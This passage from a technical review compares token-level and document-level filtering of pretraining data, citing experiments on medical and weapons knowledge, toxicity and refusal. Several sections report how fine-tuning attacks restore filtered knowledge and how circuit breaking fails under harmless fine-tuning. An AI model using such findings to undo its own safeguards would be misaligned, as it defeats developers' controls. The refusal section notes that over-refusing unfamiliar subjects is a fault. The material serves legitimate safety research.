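Unlikelihood loss goes further than masking by training the model against the harmful tokens. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced it to stop models from repeating themselves. For a token with probability p, the loss is

−log(1 − p).

This term adds 0.01 to the loss when p is 0.01 and 3.0 when p is 0.95. Its derivative with respect to the token's raw score is p, so it strongly lowers the score of a token the model is likely to produce and barely changes the score of one it would almost never produce. Masking does not directly lower the score in either case.

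Unlikelihood loss shifts probability from the harmful token to other tokens. It raises the raw score of every other token i by an amount proportional to pᵢp/(1 − p), where p is the harmful token's current probability and pᵢ is token i's. If the most likely alternative to a slur is another slur, the second slur's score rises the most.

Welleck and colleagues avoided part of this problem by combining the penalty with the ordinary loss on the correct next word, which gave the model something to produce instead of the repetition. In a harmful span, the next word is usually the one the developer wants to penalise, so the ordinary loss doesn't indicate a better continuation. When α is 1 and the penalised token has a probability above 0.5, the combined loss also raises the scores of all other tokens, including irrelevant ones, which *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) describes as undesirable.

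A mistaken label also does more damage with unlikelihood loss than with masking. Masking a harmless sentence only wastes it, but penalising it makes the model less likely to write similar harmless text. Wang and colleagues therefore masked every sentence with a toxicity score above 0.0001, but applied unlikelihood loss only to those above 0.99. When they also penalised sentences that were less certain to be toxic, the model got slightly worse. Even a correctly labelled span contains common words such as "the" and "and", which unlikelihood loss makes less likely in that context.

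### Mistakes at the edges of a span

Instructions often consist mostly of ordinary words. Suppose a developer doesn't want a model to learn medical procedures, and the corpus contains the sentence "Insert the catheter slowly and stop if you feel resistance." A classifier that marks only "catheter" leaves most of the instruction in place. Rathi and Radford tried to avoid this by extending their labels to neighbouring words, to cover all of "insert the catheter".

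If the filter masks only "catheter", the word stays in the model's input, and the model still learns to predict "slowly and stop if you feel resistance" after it. A user who asks about catheters then supplies the one word the model hasn't learned to produce. If the filter removes the word instead, the model learns an instruction about an unnamed object, although the surrounding text may reveal what the object is.

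An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how much a model can learn from the text around masked keywords. They fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on statements about invented authors, masking the loss only on the authors' names. They then asked it questions, most of which included a name.

| Training | Questions answered fully correctly | Answers containing an invented author's name |
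|---|---|---|
| None on these authors | 3.5% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.2% | 34.3% |
| Fine-tuning with names masked | 20.8% | 4.1% |

(The untrained model often copied the name from the question.) With names masked, the model learned most of the facts but rarely produced the names. Wang and colleagues wanted this result because they were looking for ways to learn from copyrighted material without reproducing it. The same result would be a failure for a developer trying to keep dangerous instructions out of a model.

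Benign text after a harmful span can also repeat or imply its content. For example, a chemistry forum post might contain a dangerous recipe followed by "so the trick is to add the acid last". A classifier that evaluates this sentence on its own may not mark it, and the model can then learn part of the recipe from it.

Hiding the original passage may even make the model memorise such a repetition more strongly. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to rewrite emails. The rewritten email always included a four-digit code, and the researchers computed the loss only on this version. The models were given the original email as context, with the code either visible or hidden. When the code was visible, the models learned to copy it and hardly memorised it, but when it was hidden, they could memorise it after only a few repetitions because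 they had no other way to predict it.

The same could happen when a filter catches the first copy of a passage but misses a later one, because removal and deletion hide the first copy while masking leaves it visible. Schwarzschild and colleagues studied exact codes in fine-tuning, so the effect may be weaker for paraphrases or in pretraining.

One remedy is to treat exact repetitions as part of the span. In *Surprise Masking*, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) masked private data that a reference model predicted poorly. They also masked identical passages in related documents, though this doesn't catch paraphrases.

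Another remedy is to add a margin around each span, but this lowers precision more for short spans. If a filter removes 20 extra tokens on each side of a 100-token span and all 40 are benign, precision falls from 100% to 71%. For a 10-token span, it falls to 20%.

Some text that improves a harmful ability may not look harmful. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier is meant to detect medical knowledge, while the real target is any text that improves medical ability. A general lesson in following a laboratory protocol might make a model better at dangerous work without containing anything a filter would mark, and filtering more text around harmful spans wouldn't help.

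### Ignorance or understanding

Removal is a better choice than masking when the developer wants the model to be ignorant of the material, as with instructions for making weapons. Masking leaves the model able to represent the instructions, which could help it explain or improve a document that a user supplies. Masking may also make the capability easier to restore through further training. Rathi and Radford needed less fine-tuning to restore medical ability after masking than after removal.

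Masking is usually better when the model should understand the material without producing it, as with hateful language. Wang and colleagues found that masking improved a model's ability to recognise toxic text while adding little to the toxicity of its own writing. Removal takes away the examples from which the model would learn to recognise such text. Unlikelihood loss also suits this aim, but it is a poor way to keep the model from learning the material, because the model still processes the passage.

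Some developers want to keep a model's ability to produce harmful material but control when the model uses it. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) placed a special token before each hazardous sentence in a biology corpus. They masked the loss on this token but trained on the sentence as usual. They then fine-tuned the model to answer hazardous questions when the token was present and refuse them when it was absent. The deployed model normally runs without the token, so it refuses these questions.

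Lee and colleagues argue that a model needs hazardous knowledge to refuse precisely, and that without it the model may also refuse harmless questions about virology. In their experiments, models that retained more of this knowledge refused more selectively. Because the knowledge is still in the model, they assume that the developer keeps the weights private. Removing the knowledge is safer for a model that anyone can download and fine-tune.

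### The unit and the treatment are separate choices

Filtering involves two separate choices, which text to act on and what to do with it, so a developer can mask a whole document instead of dropping it. A fully masked document contributes no gradient, just like a dropped one, but its tokens still count toward the length of the training run. Suppose the run covers 100 billion tokens and a filter flags 10 billion. The model learns to predict 100 billion tokens if the developer replaces the flagged documents with others, but only 90 billion if the developer masks them.

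A document-level method can also penalize a document instead of skipping it. *DETER* describes a method that trains against whole medical documents during pretraining.

Tyagi and colleagues tested several treatments on the same selected tokens. They fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on coding conversations containing invented private values, such as account IDs and recovery credentials. They gave the model about the first three quarters of each value and checked whether any of 128 attempts approximately completed the rest.

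| Treatment | Private values recovered | Coding tasks solved within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 60.6% |
| Mask the loss | 2.3% | 66.9% |
| Block attention to the tokens but keep their loss | 4.0% | 50.0% |
| Mask the loss and block attention | 4.0% | 67.7% |
| Reduce the tokens' gradients to a quarter | 32.0% | 50.0% |
| Drop every example that contains a selected token | 2.0% | 28.0% |

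Masking the loss and dropping whole examples protected the private values about equally well, but dropping examples left the model much worse at coding. This is weaker evidence for acting on tokens than it appears, because dropping examples also increased repetition. Only 293 of 11,250 conversations remained, and because the number of training steps stayed the same, the model went through each about 77 times, compared with twice under the other treatments. The loss of coding ability could come from the missing examples, the heavy repetition or both. All but the first two rows also come from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

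To isolate the effect of granularity, researchers would need to apply the same treatment to whole documents and to spans, and match the number of benign tokens the models train on. To isolate the effect of the treatment, they would need to apply different treatments to the same selected text, as Tyagi and colleagues did for the treatments that kept every conversation. An experiment that compares masking tokens with dropping documents changes both granularity and treatment, so its result can't be attributed to granularity alone.

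## Removing knowledge: experiments comparing token and document filters

A token filter can improve on a document filter only if the document filter leaves unwanted knowledge in the model or removes wanted knowledge. Two studies of document-level filtering tested for both failures in models trained without weapons-related text.

### What document filters achieve on their own

Chen and colleagues pretrained pairs of models, one on unfiltered data and the other on data without the documents that their weapons classifier had flagged. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool, so both models trained on the same number of examples. They then tested both on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge. Filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of error of 0.4 points. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points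 by which the unfiltered model beat chance, or 33%.

Two thirds of the measured knowledge therefore remained. It could have come from harmful passages in mixed-content documents, from wholly harmful documents that the classifier missed, or from ordinary chemistry and biology that helps a model work out the answers. A token filter mainly addresses the first source, and the experiment can't show how much that source contributed.

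The filter did not significantly lower scores on tests of prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge and natural science. Stricter filtering mainly hurt chemistry and biology scores. Chen and colleagues also tried a two-step filter that added a larger model with written instructions. That model had been the most accurate classifier on their artificial test documents, but the two-step filter slightly raised the weapons score. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents.

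O'Brien and colleagues got a larger effect with their biology filters, in models with 6.9 billion parameters. They tested the models on the biology part of WMDP. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on it, so they removed the 405 questions that three other language models all answered correctly from the answer options alone. In a second test, they hid the options and checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability to.

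| Test | Unfiltered model | Four filtered models | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, guessable questions removed | 43.0% | 34.0% to 36.8% | 25% |
| Options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% to 26.8% | 25% |
| Average of four general benchmarks | 56.1% | 55.5% to 57.9% | varies |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did better when they could compare the options, perhaps because they retained some knowledge or because the questions still contained hints. Unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format doesn't explain their lower scores, since a filtered and an unfiltered model both improved by about two points when the researchers trained them on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice items.

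The filter achieved this despite some crude mistakes, such as removing a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cut short by the Covid pandemic and a news report on how the Omicron variant affected oil prices. A token filter could have kept almost all of the text in both. But the general benchmarks show no sign that losing such pages hurt the models, so a finer filter would have little room to improve the scores.

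The filtered models were also hard to retrain on the dangerous topics. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about those topics. The models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by methods applied after training. One of those methods, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia text. The same text did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

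Filtering didn't stop the models from using dangerous information in a prompt. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. A finer filter would probably have the same weakness, because finding an answer in a passage mostly takes general reading ability.

### Medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge

Rathi and Radford compared token and document filtering. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as the forget domain and biology as the closest part of the retain domain. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. In early trials with a more general web corpus, even their largest models did badly on the relevant tests, so a filter would have had nothing to remove.

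Both classifiers used the same underlying language model, with 224 million parameters. Except when studying thresholds, Rathi and Radford used the threshold that gave each classifier its best F1. The document classifier reached an F1 of 0.94 and the token classifier 0.89. These scores measure different tasks, but they give no reason to think the results came from an unusually weak document classifier.

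The main measure was loss on text the models had not seen: medical papers from PubMed, biology papers from bioRxiv, and papers on other subjects from arXiv and a philosophy archive. Rathi and Radford removed off-topic tokens from these test sets with the labelling method that had produced the token classifier's training examples. This kept medical passages out of the biology score, but it also gave token filtering an advantage, because the medical test set then consisted mainly of the kind of token the filter was built to find.

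They also acknowledge that masking acts directly on the loss, so it may look more effective when measured by loss than it is. They therefore tested whether their largest models could answer questions as well.

### Equal medical loss, less damage to biology

A developer can make any filter remove more medical knowledge by lowering its threshold, so comparing one document-filtered model with one token-filtered model doesn't show which method is better. Rathi and Radford therefore varied the thresholds of both filters, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting and plotted medical loss against biology loss.

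For the same medical loss, token filtering consistently gave a lower biology loss than document filtering. This comparison is the best evidence that granularity itself matters, because the filters removed equal amounts of medical ability. The result also fits the researchers' finding that only half of the text in the flagged documents was medical.

The sweep covers one model size and measures only loss, so it doesn't show how large the advantage would be on practical tasks or in a model many times larger.

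### What a slowdown of 7,000 means

To express the effect of a filter at different model sizes, Rathi and Radford calculated a compute slowdown:

slowdown = C_filtered / C_unfiltered.

The slowdown is the compute used to train the filtered model (C_filtered) divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss (C_unfiltered). For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal.

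These slowdowns can be converted to model sizes. Rathi and Radford trained each model on an amount of text proportional to its number of parameters, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. A slowdown of 30 therefore means that the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 1.8 billion / √30, or roughly 330 million, parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to about 22 million parameters.

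The smallest model in the series had 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 probably depends on extending the measured trend to smaller models. Even without this extension, if the token-filtered model was worse at medical text than the smallest unfiltered model, that alone implies a nearly 900-fold slowdown.

A large slowdown can correspond to a much smaller difference in loss, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, a 30-fold slowdown means the loss is 19% higher than an unfiltered model's, and a 7,000-fold slowdown means it is 56% higher. The exponent is only an illustration, but the same pattern holds for any small exponent.

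The slowdowns also don't compare the filters at the same loss of biology performance, because each filter used the threshold that gave it the highest F1 score. Some of the gap may come from how much medical text each threshold removed. The sweep avoids this problem, but the slowdowns are useful for showing how the effect changes with scale.

Both filters became more effective as the models grew. An unfiltered model can use extra capacity and training to learn more medicine, but a filtered one has little medical text to learn from, so it falls further behind. Token filtering caused a larger slowdown than document filtering at every model size.

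Rathi and Radford also tested when filtering has to start. In models with up to 521 million parameters, waiting until 40% of the way through training to mask medical tokens made the filter about ten times less effective.

### Exam questions and free answers

On medical exams, the difference between the filters was much smaller. After some training in answering multiple-choice questions, the filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering gave lower scores than document filtering on the US exam and on the medical subjects in MMLU. Neither filter noticeably reduced scores in subjects far from medicine.

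Multiple-choice accuracy can't show much further loss of knowledge once a model is guessing. One filter might leave a model with traces of medical knowledge and the other with almost none, yet both models could score about 25% on four-option questions.

Rathi and Radford also tested the models' written answers, which can reveal more. They asked health questions that people commonly type into search engines, and Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, graded the answers for relevance, coherence and correctness. Token filtering made the answers much worse, while document filtering had a smaller effect. On a set of general instructions, the filtered models did only slightly worse than the unfiltered one.

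The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper gives two sets of figures:

| Where the figures appear | Fall in correctness | Fall in relevance and coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | 10 times | 4 times |
| Caption of the figure | up to 20 times | 3 times |

The caption may give the strongest result from either token method, which would explain the higher figure for correctness but not the lower one for relevance and coherence. The safest reading is that correctness fell by a factor of at least ten, and relevance and coherence by a factor of three or four.

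Sample answers make the difference between the filters clearer. One question asked how adults usually get botulism, a form of poisoning caused by a bacterial toxin:

| Model | Main explanation in the answer |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Food contaminated with *Clostridium botulinum* |
| Document filtering | Foodborne illness, with *Salmonella* and other wrong microbes as examples |
| Token masking | Bullying, peer pressure and social media |
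| Token removal | Cell division |

The document-filtered model gave the wrong cause for botulism but still linked it to contaminated food. It also recommended blood thinners for a blood clot in an artery, which is largely right, while the model trained with masking described the clot as an infection. These are two of only five sample questions, but they fit the idea that a model learns some medical knowledge from the documents that a document filter keeps.

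### Fine-tuning attacks on medical ignorance

Rathi and Radford measured tamper resistance by fine-tuning each model on PubMed papers until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. They compared the filters with RMU, a method that alters a finished model so that its internal representations of the unwanted domain become close to random. The results for the models with 1.8 billion parameters were:

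| Protection | Fine-tuning tokens needed, relative to RMU | Relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1 | 0.7 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 | 1 |
| Token masking | 3 | 2 |
| Token removal | 13 | 8.7 |

Filtering tokens therefore doubled the attacker's work compared with filtering documents if the model could still see the medical words, and raised it almost ninefold if it couldn't. The same classifier chose the tokens for both masking and removal, so the difference between the two results comes from how the tokens were treated.

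Document filtering was only modestly better than RMU in this test, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found their document filters more than ten times as durable as methods applied after training. The two attacks had different goals: Rathi and Radford stopped their attack when the model could predict medical text as well as before, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions about dangerous biology. A model may pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it learns the facts in them.

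### A second comparison, with different settings

*DETER* also compares document and token filters on medicine, using models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. It mainly studied active suppression, which trains against medical documents during pretraining, and used the two filters as baselines. The document filter removed the highest-scoring documents, up to 20% of the corpus's tokens. This caught 99% of the medical documents, but fewer than half of the documents removed were medical. The token filter replaced 15% of tokens with placeholders, or 20% for the largest model.

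In the table below, damage means the increase in loss on the correct answers to exam questions, compared with an unfiltered model. General loss is the change in loss on ordinary web text. The last column gives the number of PubMed tokens an attacker needed to lower the filtered model's loss on medical papers to the unfiltered model's level.

| Parameters | Filter | General loss | Biology damage | Medical damage | Biology ÷ medical | Fine-tuning tokens |
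|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | Document | −0.03 | 0.49 | 1.39 | 0.35 | 130,000 |
| 113 million | Token | +0.02 | 0.80 | 2.39 | 0.33 | 160,000 |
| 224 million | Document | −0.02 | 0.30 | 1.24 | 0.24 | 120,000 |
| 224 million | Token | +0.03 | 0.61 | 2.47 | 0.25 | 180,000 |
| 521 million | Document | −0.02 | 0.40 | 1.37 | 0.29 | 120,000 |
| 521 million | Token | +0.03 | 0.72 | 2.61 | 0.28 | 180,000 |
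| 1.03 billion | Document | −0.02 | 0.44 | 1.27 | 0.35 | 100,000 |
| 1.03 billion | Token | +0.06 | 1.01 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 230,000 |

Token filtering removed about twice as much medical ability as document filtering, but it also removed about twice as much biology ability, so the biology loss relative to the medical loss was almost the same for both filters. An attacker needed between 1.26 and 2.16 times as many tokens to undo token filtering as to undo document filtering.

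Token filtering also gave a higher general loss at every size. This is partly because the test text consisted of pages that the document filter would have kept. The document-filtered models had trained only on such pages, which probably explains why they did slightly better on them than the unfiltered models. But token filtering also did more damage on exam questions outside medicine and biology, where it raised loss by 0.12 at the largest size, compared with 0.03 for document filtering. Placeholders disrupt the surrounding text and may leave the model with less practice at predicting real words.

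### Why one setting per filter isn't enough

The nearly equal ratios don't contradict Rathi and Radford's sweep, because the sweep compared biology loss at equal medical loss. In *DETER*, the token filter did far more medical damage than the document filter. A fair comparison requires knowing how the document filter would have affected biology if it had done as much medical damage.

Suppose the document filter at the largest size were made strict enough to raise its medical damage from 1.27 to 3.04. If biology damage rose in proportion, it would reach about 1.05, almost the same as the token filter's 1.01. But a stricter document filter has to drop pages with less and less medical text, so biology damage would probably rise faster. If it reached 1.5, token filtering would clearly be better.

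A milder token filter that did only 1.27 of medical damage might do 0.2 of damage to biology, which would be better than the document filter, or 0.6, which would be worse. The published results are consistent with both. The researchers also pretrained each model only once, so the difference between ratios of 0.33 and 0.35 could be chance.

They did vary the token filter's strength in their smallest models, hiding between 9.2% and 50% of tokens. However, they compared these models with only one setting of the document filter, and they chose the 15% rate to match the general loss of active suppression, not that of document filtering. Rathi and Radford's sweep is therefore the better test of which filter has the better trade-off.

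Token removal resisted attack better than document filtering in both papers, but by different amounts. Restoring the removed knowledge took 8.7 times as much fine-tuning after token removal as after document filtering in Rathi and Radford's largest model, and 2.16 times as much in the largest *DETER* model. *DETER* used a smaller model, a different optimizer (the algorithm that updates the parameters), and different filter thresholds. Token filtering's advantage grew with model size in *DETER*, but the largest increase coincided with the change from hiding 15% of tokens to hiding 20%, so size may not be the only cause.

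### What an attacker gets back

At the largest size, the attacks in *DETER* needed only 100,000 tokens to undo document filtering by this measure and 230,000 to undo token filtering, roughly the lengths of one novel and two. The extra text would matter little to an attacker who can fine-tune a model.

But restoring the loss on medical papers did not restore medical knowledge. The researchers gave the models medical questions as soon as their loss on PubMed papers matched the unfiltered model's. The table shows how much their loss on the correct answers still exceeded the unfiltered model's.

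| Parameters | Document filtering, before attack | Document filtering, after | Token filtering, before attack | Token filtering, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.36 | 1.39 | 2.40 | 2.14 |
| 224 million | 1.26 | 1.32 | 2.54 | 2.29 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 1.54 | 2.64 | 2.34 |

The attack barely helped the token-filtered models with medical questions, and the document-filtered models got slightly worse. The models had apparently learned how medical papers are written without learning much of the medicine that the questions tested. The number of tokens needed to match a loss is therefore a poor estimate of the effort needed to rebuild a useful skill.

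The researchers also continued the attack on their two largest models, up to 16 million tokens for the largest. Even then, the token-filtered models did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered ones. On this measure, the token filter kept its advantage long after the models' loss on medical papers had recovered.

### Training against documents or tokens

Active suppression needed much more fine-tuning to undo than either filter. *DETER* combined suppression with document filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it added one step that used some of the removed documents as negative examples, making medical text less likely. At the largest model size, undoing this took 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning, about 20 times as many as document filtering alone and nine times as many as token filtering. Suppression did more medical damage than token filtering but less biology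 damage (0.59, compared with 1.01).

A document-level method can therefore beat a token filter on both counts if it does more than leave documents out. The two methods differ in how they treat the data as well as in the unit they act on, so this result doesn't show that documents are the better unit.

To isolate the effect of granularity, the researchers applied the same suppression either to whole documents or only to their medical tokens. One version of the token method covered all the tokens classified as medical, and another covered only the highest-scoring 20%. The researchers ran the test on models with 113 million parameters, using two optimizers, AdamW and Muon. The biology measure is the increase in loss on biology papers divided by the increase on medical papers, so a lower figure means that suppression affected medicine more selectively.

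| Method | Biology ÷ medical, AdamW | Fine-tuning needed, AdamW | Biology ÷ medical, Muon | Fine-tuning needed, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering only | 1.41 | 1.00× | 1.29 | 1.00× |
| Plus suppression of medical tokens, two versions | 1.01 and 1.03 | 1.81× and 1.96× | 1.04 and 1.12 | 2.43× and 2.94× |
| Plus suppression of whole documents | 1.08 | 2.00× | 1.11 | 3.05× |

Suppressing whole documents always made models more resistant to fine-tuning. Suppressing only the medical tokens usually preserved more biology knowledge, although one version with Muon was no better than the whole-document method. Most of the differences were small, and general loss was about the same.

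The choice of documents probably reduced the benefit of token-level suppression. The researchers suppressed only the documents that looked most medical, in which about 71% of tokens were medical, so there was relatively little other text to protect. Some of the unmarked tokens may also have helped the model learn medicine, and the token classifier made mistakes. The researchers suggest that the token-level method could be more useful if suppression covered a wider range of documents, with more biology mixed in.

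The table also shows that the results depend heavily on the test. With document filtering alone, loss rose more on biology papers than on medical papers, giving ratios above 1, which suggests that the filter was badly aimed. On exam questions, the same kind of filter did only about a third as much damage to biology as to medicine, so by that measure it seems to have worked fairly well.

### When granularity matters for knowledge

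Token filtering has a larger advantage over document filtering when the unwanted knowledge is spread thinly across documents, as medicine was in Rathi and Radford's corpus. If a dangerous procedure appears almost entirely in specialist papers on it, dropping those papers removes nearly all of the unwanted knowledge and little useful text.

Dangerous biology may be closer to the specialist case, which could explain why O'Brien and colleagues got good results with a document filter. Their word list caught 98% of the dangerous documents in their tests. Those documents were mostly papers about the dangerous topics or rewritten versions of them, so the tests didn't measure how many short dangerous passages remained in other pages. But the filtered models scored at chance when the answer options were hidden, so whatever remained wasn't enough for them to learn the answers.

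Mentions of a fact that remain in kept documents matter only if there are enough of them for the model to learn from, so a token filter adds little when a document filter already drops nearly every mention. Even small leaks can lower loss on the filtered subject, as in the experiment by Shilov and colleagues with Spanish stories, but a slightly lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model can use the knowledge.

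A developer could also combine the two methods, using a document filter to drop pages that are mostly about the forget domain and then a token filter to remove scattered passages from the rest. This would avoid filling whole pages with placeholders and would still catch material that the document filter misses. None of these studies tested this combination, although *DETER* suggests a related one of token filtering and active suppression.

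Granularity probably matters more for larger models, which need fewer examples to learn something and usually train on more text. Rathi and Radford's largest model trained on roughly 36 billion tokens, compared with 550 billion for the models of O'Brien and colleagues. If an equal share of harmful text passed both filters, O'Brien and colleagues' models would train on about 15 times as much of it. But the experiments with token filters used models of at most 1.8 billion parameters, and those with larger models used only document filters. None of these studies tested token filtering on weapons knowledge, so its advantage there is extrapolated from medicine.

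If a developer keeps the weights private and doesn't let users fine-tune the model, the written answers are more relevant than the attacks, and they favour token filtering more clearly than the exam scores do. If anyone can download the weights, resistance to fine-tuning matters too. Token removal did better than document filtering in both sets of attacks, but the largest gain depended on hiding the words, and actively suppressing whole documents did better still in *DETER*.

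## Changing behaviour: experiments on toxicity, refusal and values

A developer who wants a model to be ignorant of medicine has to withhold particular facts. But removing every insult from the corpus would still leave all the words and grammar needed to write one, such as "nobody would miss you". The developer also usually wants the model to recognise abuse so that it can decline to write it, and the model may need examples of abuse to learn this.

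### Writing toxic text and recognising it

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, gave early evidence that a developer who chooses a content filter may have to decide between a model that identifies toxic text well and one that writes less of it. Fine-tuning reduced the effects of filtering but didn't eliminate them.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* whether the extra toxicity still matters once a developer corrects the model after pretraining. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of text from C4, plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan text made up 0% to 25% of the mixture. The models without 4chan text trained only on documents that C4's word list had strictly filtered.

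Models that had trained on more 4chan text wrote more toxic text themselves, but they were also better at telling toxic statements from harmless ones. Li and colleagues explain the second effect by how a model represents concepts. Suppose each concept i corresponds to a direction vᵢ, of length 1, in the model's internal vectors. They define

entanglement of concept i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all other concepts j.

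If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8, pushing the internal vectors one unit along the toxicity direction also moves them 0.8 units along another concept's direction, so suppressing toxicity disturbs that concept too. In a toy model that had to fit 12 features into 4 dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others. As their share of the data grew, their entanglement fell toward the average.

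Li and colleagues then steered the larger models away from toxicity by shifting their internal vectors as they generated text. Without steering, toxicity rose with the share of 4chan text in the training data, but with steering it was lowest at a moderate share.

This experiment added 4chan as a whole source, so it varied the amount of toxic text but not the size of the unit that a filter removes. 4chan posts also differ from C4 in their slang and quarrelsome style, so the models may have benefited from the informal language rather than the abuse.

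The finding seems to conflict with the success of document filters against weapons knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues reconcile the two by distinguishing precise knowledge from propensities such as toxicity. They speculate that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to resist it, but only when the harm is a propensity. This hypothesis fits the results, but it rests on comparing separate studies that used different models, filters and attacks.

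### Toxic sentences in Reddit documents

Wang and colleagues came closer to testing mixed-content documents. They repeated the last 4 billion tokens of pretraining for an OLMo model with 1 billion parameters, replacing about 5% of the text with Reddit documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. OLMo's original training data had passed that filter, so the model had seen little toxic text before.

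A classifier then scored every sentence. Only 34 million of the 212 million Reddit tokens, or 16%, were in sentences that it rated as almost certainly toxic. Another 81 million were in doubtful sentences, and 97 million, or 46%, were in sentences that it rated as harmless. The researchers compared five ways of handling them:

| Model | Harmless sentences | Doubtful sentences | Toxic sentences | Perplexity on harmless Reddit text |
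|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (no added Reddit documents) | Absent | Absent | Absent | 18.78 |
| Harmless sentences only | Trained on | Deleted | Deleted | 17.19 |
| All sentences | Trained on | Trained on | Trained on | 17.41 |
| Masking | Trained on | Masked | Masked | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood loss | Trained on | Trained on | Penalised | 17.91 |

Wang and colleagues measured toxic output by having each model continue 2,000 prompts and scoring the continuations with Perspective. They also tested how well each model recognised toxicity, by training a linear classifier on its internal vectors to separate toxic comments from harmless ones.

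The control produced the least toxic text but was worst at recognition. Training on all the sentences improved recognition but made the model's output much more toxic. Training on only the harmless sentences did not improve recognition, which suggests that the benefit comes from the toxic text and not from Reddit's informal style. Masking and unlikelihood loss gave the best recognition and added little toxic output.

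The first two rows of the table also compare document-level with sentence-level filtering. The control corresponds to dropping the Reddit documents whole, and the second model to deleting only their toxic and doubtful sentences. Deleting sentences kept 97 million tokens of harmless text, and the second model predicted that kind of text better than the control did. It was no better at recognising toxicity, because both methods remove the toxic sentences.

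Masking lets the model see those sentences, but it must be applied to units smaller than a whole document to leave any text from which the model can learn what they mean.

In shorter runs of 1 billion tokens, the researchers varied the amount of toxic Reddit text from 20 million to 320 million tokens. Adding more improved the model's recognition of toxicity under both ordinary training and masking, but toxic output rose much less with masking. The additional text helped less with unlikelihood loss. In the main runs, unlikelihood loss also left the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text than masking did, perhaps because it pushed the model away from Reddit's style in general.

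Masking kept its advantage after Wang and colleagues trained the models to follow instructions. But a linear classifier can find information in a model that the model doesn't use, so better recognition on this test doesn't mean an assistant would decline more harmful requests. Wang and colleagues also introduced the toxic documents only at the very end of pretraining, and masking might work differently over a full run.

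### Refusing questions about a missing subject

Rathi and Radford tested refusal directly, though for medicine rather than abuse. They fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions in a single sentence and answer general questions as usual, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

| Pretraining | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of general questions |
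|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Baseline | Baseline |
| Token removal | About twice the baseline | No notable increase |
| Token masking | Slightly below the baseline | No notable increase |
| Document filtering | Slightly more often than general questions | Almost as often as health questions |

Removing the medical tokens made the model easier to control on medical questions, even though it had the least medical knowledge. The document-filtered model largely failed to learn which questions to refuse.

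Rathi and Radford attribute their result to the model learning to separate tokens it has trained on from tokens it has not. A health question is full of words the model has hardly ever seen, so refusing unfamiliar text is an easy rule to learn. The rule wouldn't work for toxicity, since a model trained on clean text has still seen most of the words in an insult. This would reconcile their result with Li and colleagues' findings.

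If the filtered models only detect unfamiliar text, they should be able to tell medicine from other subjects but not one branch of medicine from another. Linear classifiers trained on the filtered models' internal vectors separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as those trained on the unfiltered model's, but did badly at separating neurology from infectious disease. This fits the explanation, although classifiers trained on any model that knew little medicine would probably do badly at the second task, whatever rule the model used to refuse.

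Removal helped with refusal, but masking didn't. Neither method trains the model to predict medical tokens, but under masking the model still processes them as context. Refusal therefore more likely depends on whether the model has seen the tokens at all than on whether it has learned to predict them.

The explanation fits document filtering less well. Medical passages remained in the documents that the filter kept, so medical words should have been more familiar to the document-filtered model than to the token-filtered one, and less familiar than to the unfiltered one. Its refusal rate should then have fallen between theirs. Instead, it was worse than the unfiltered model at telling the two kinds of question apart. Perhaps it knew too little medicine to recognise the topic but had seen too much for the topic to look strange, though Rathi and Radford's experiment can't settle this.

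A better test would use harmless questions on a subject that was also missing from the training data, such as an invented sport. A model that refuses questions about unfamiliar subjects would refuse these too, which would be a serious fault in an assistant, since users often ask about things newer than its training data. The general questions in Rathi and Radford's test came from a broad set of instructions with the medical ones removed, so they can't show whether the model would also refuse questions about neighbouring subjects such as biology.

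### Marking sentences instead of removing them

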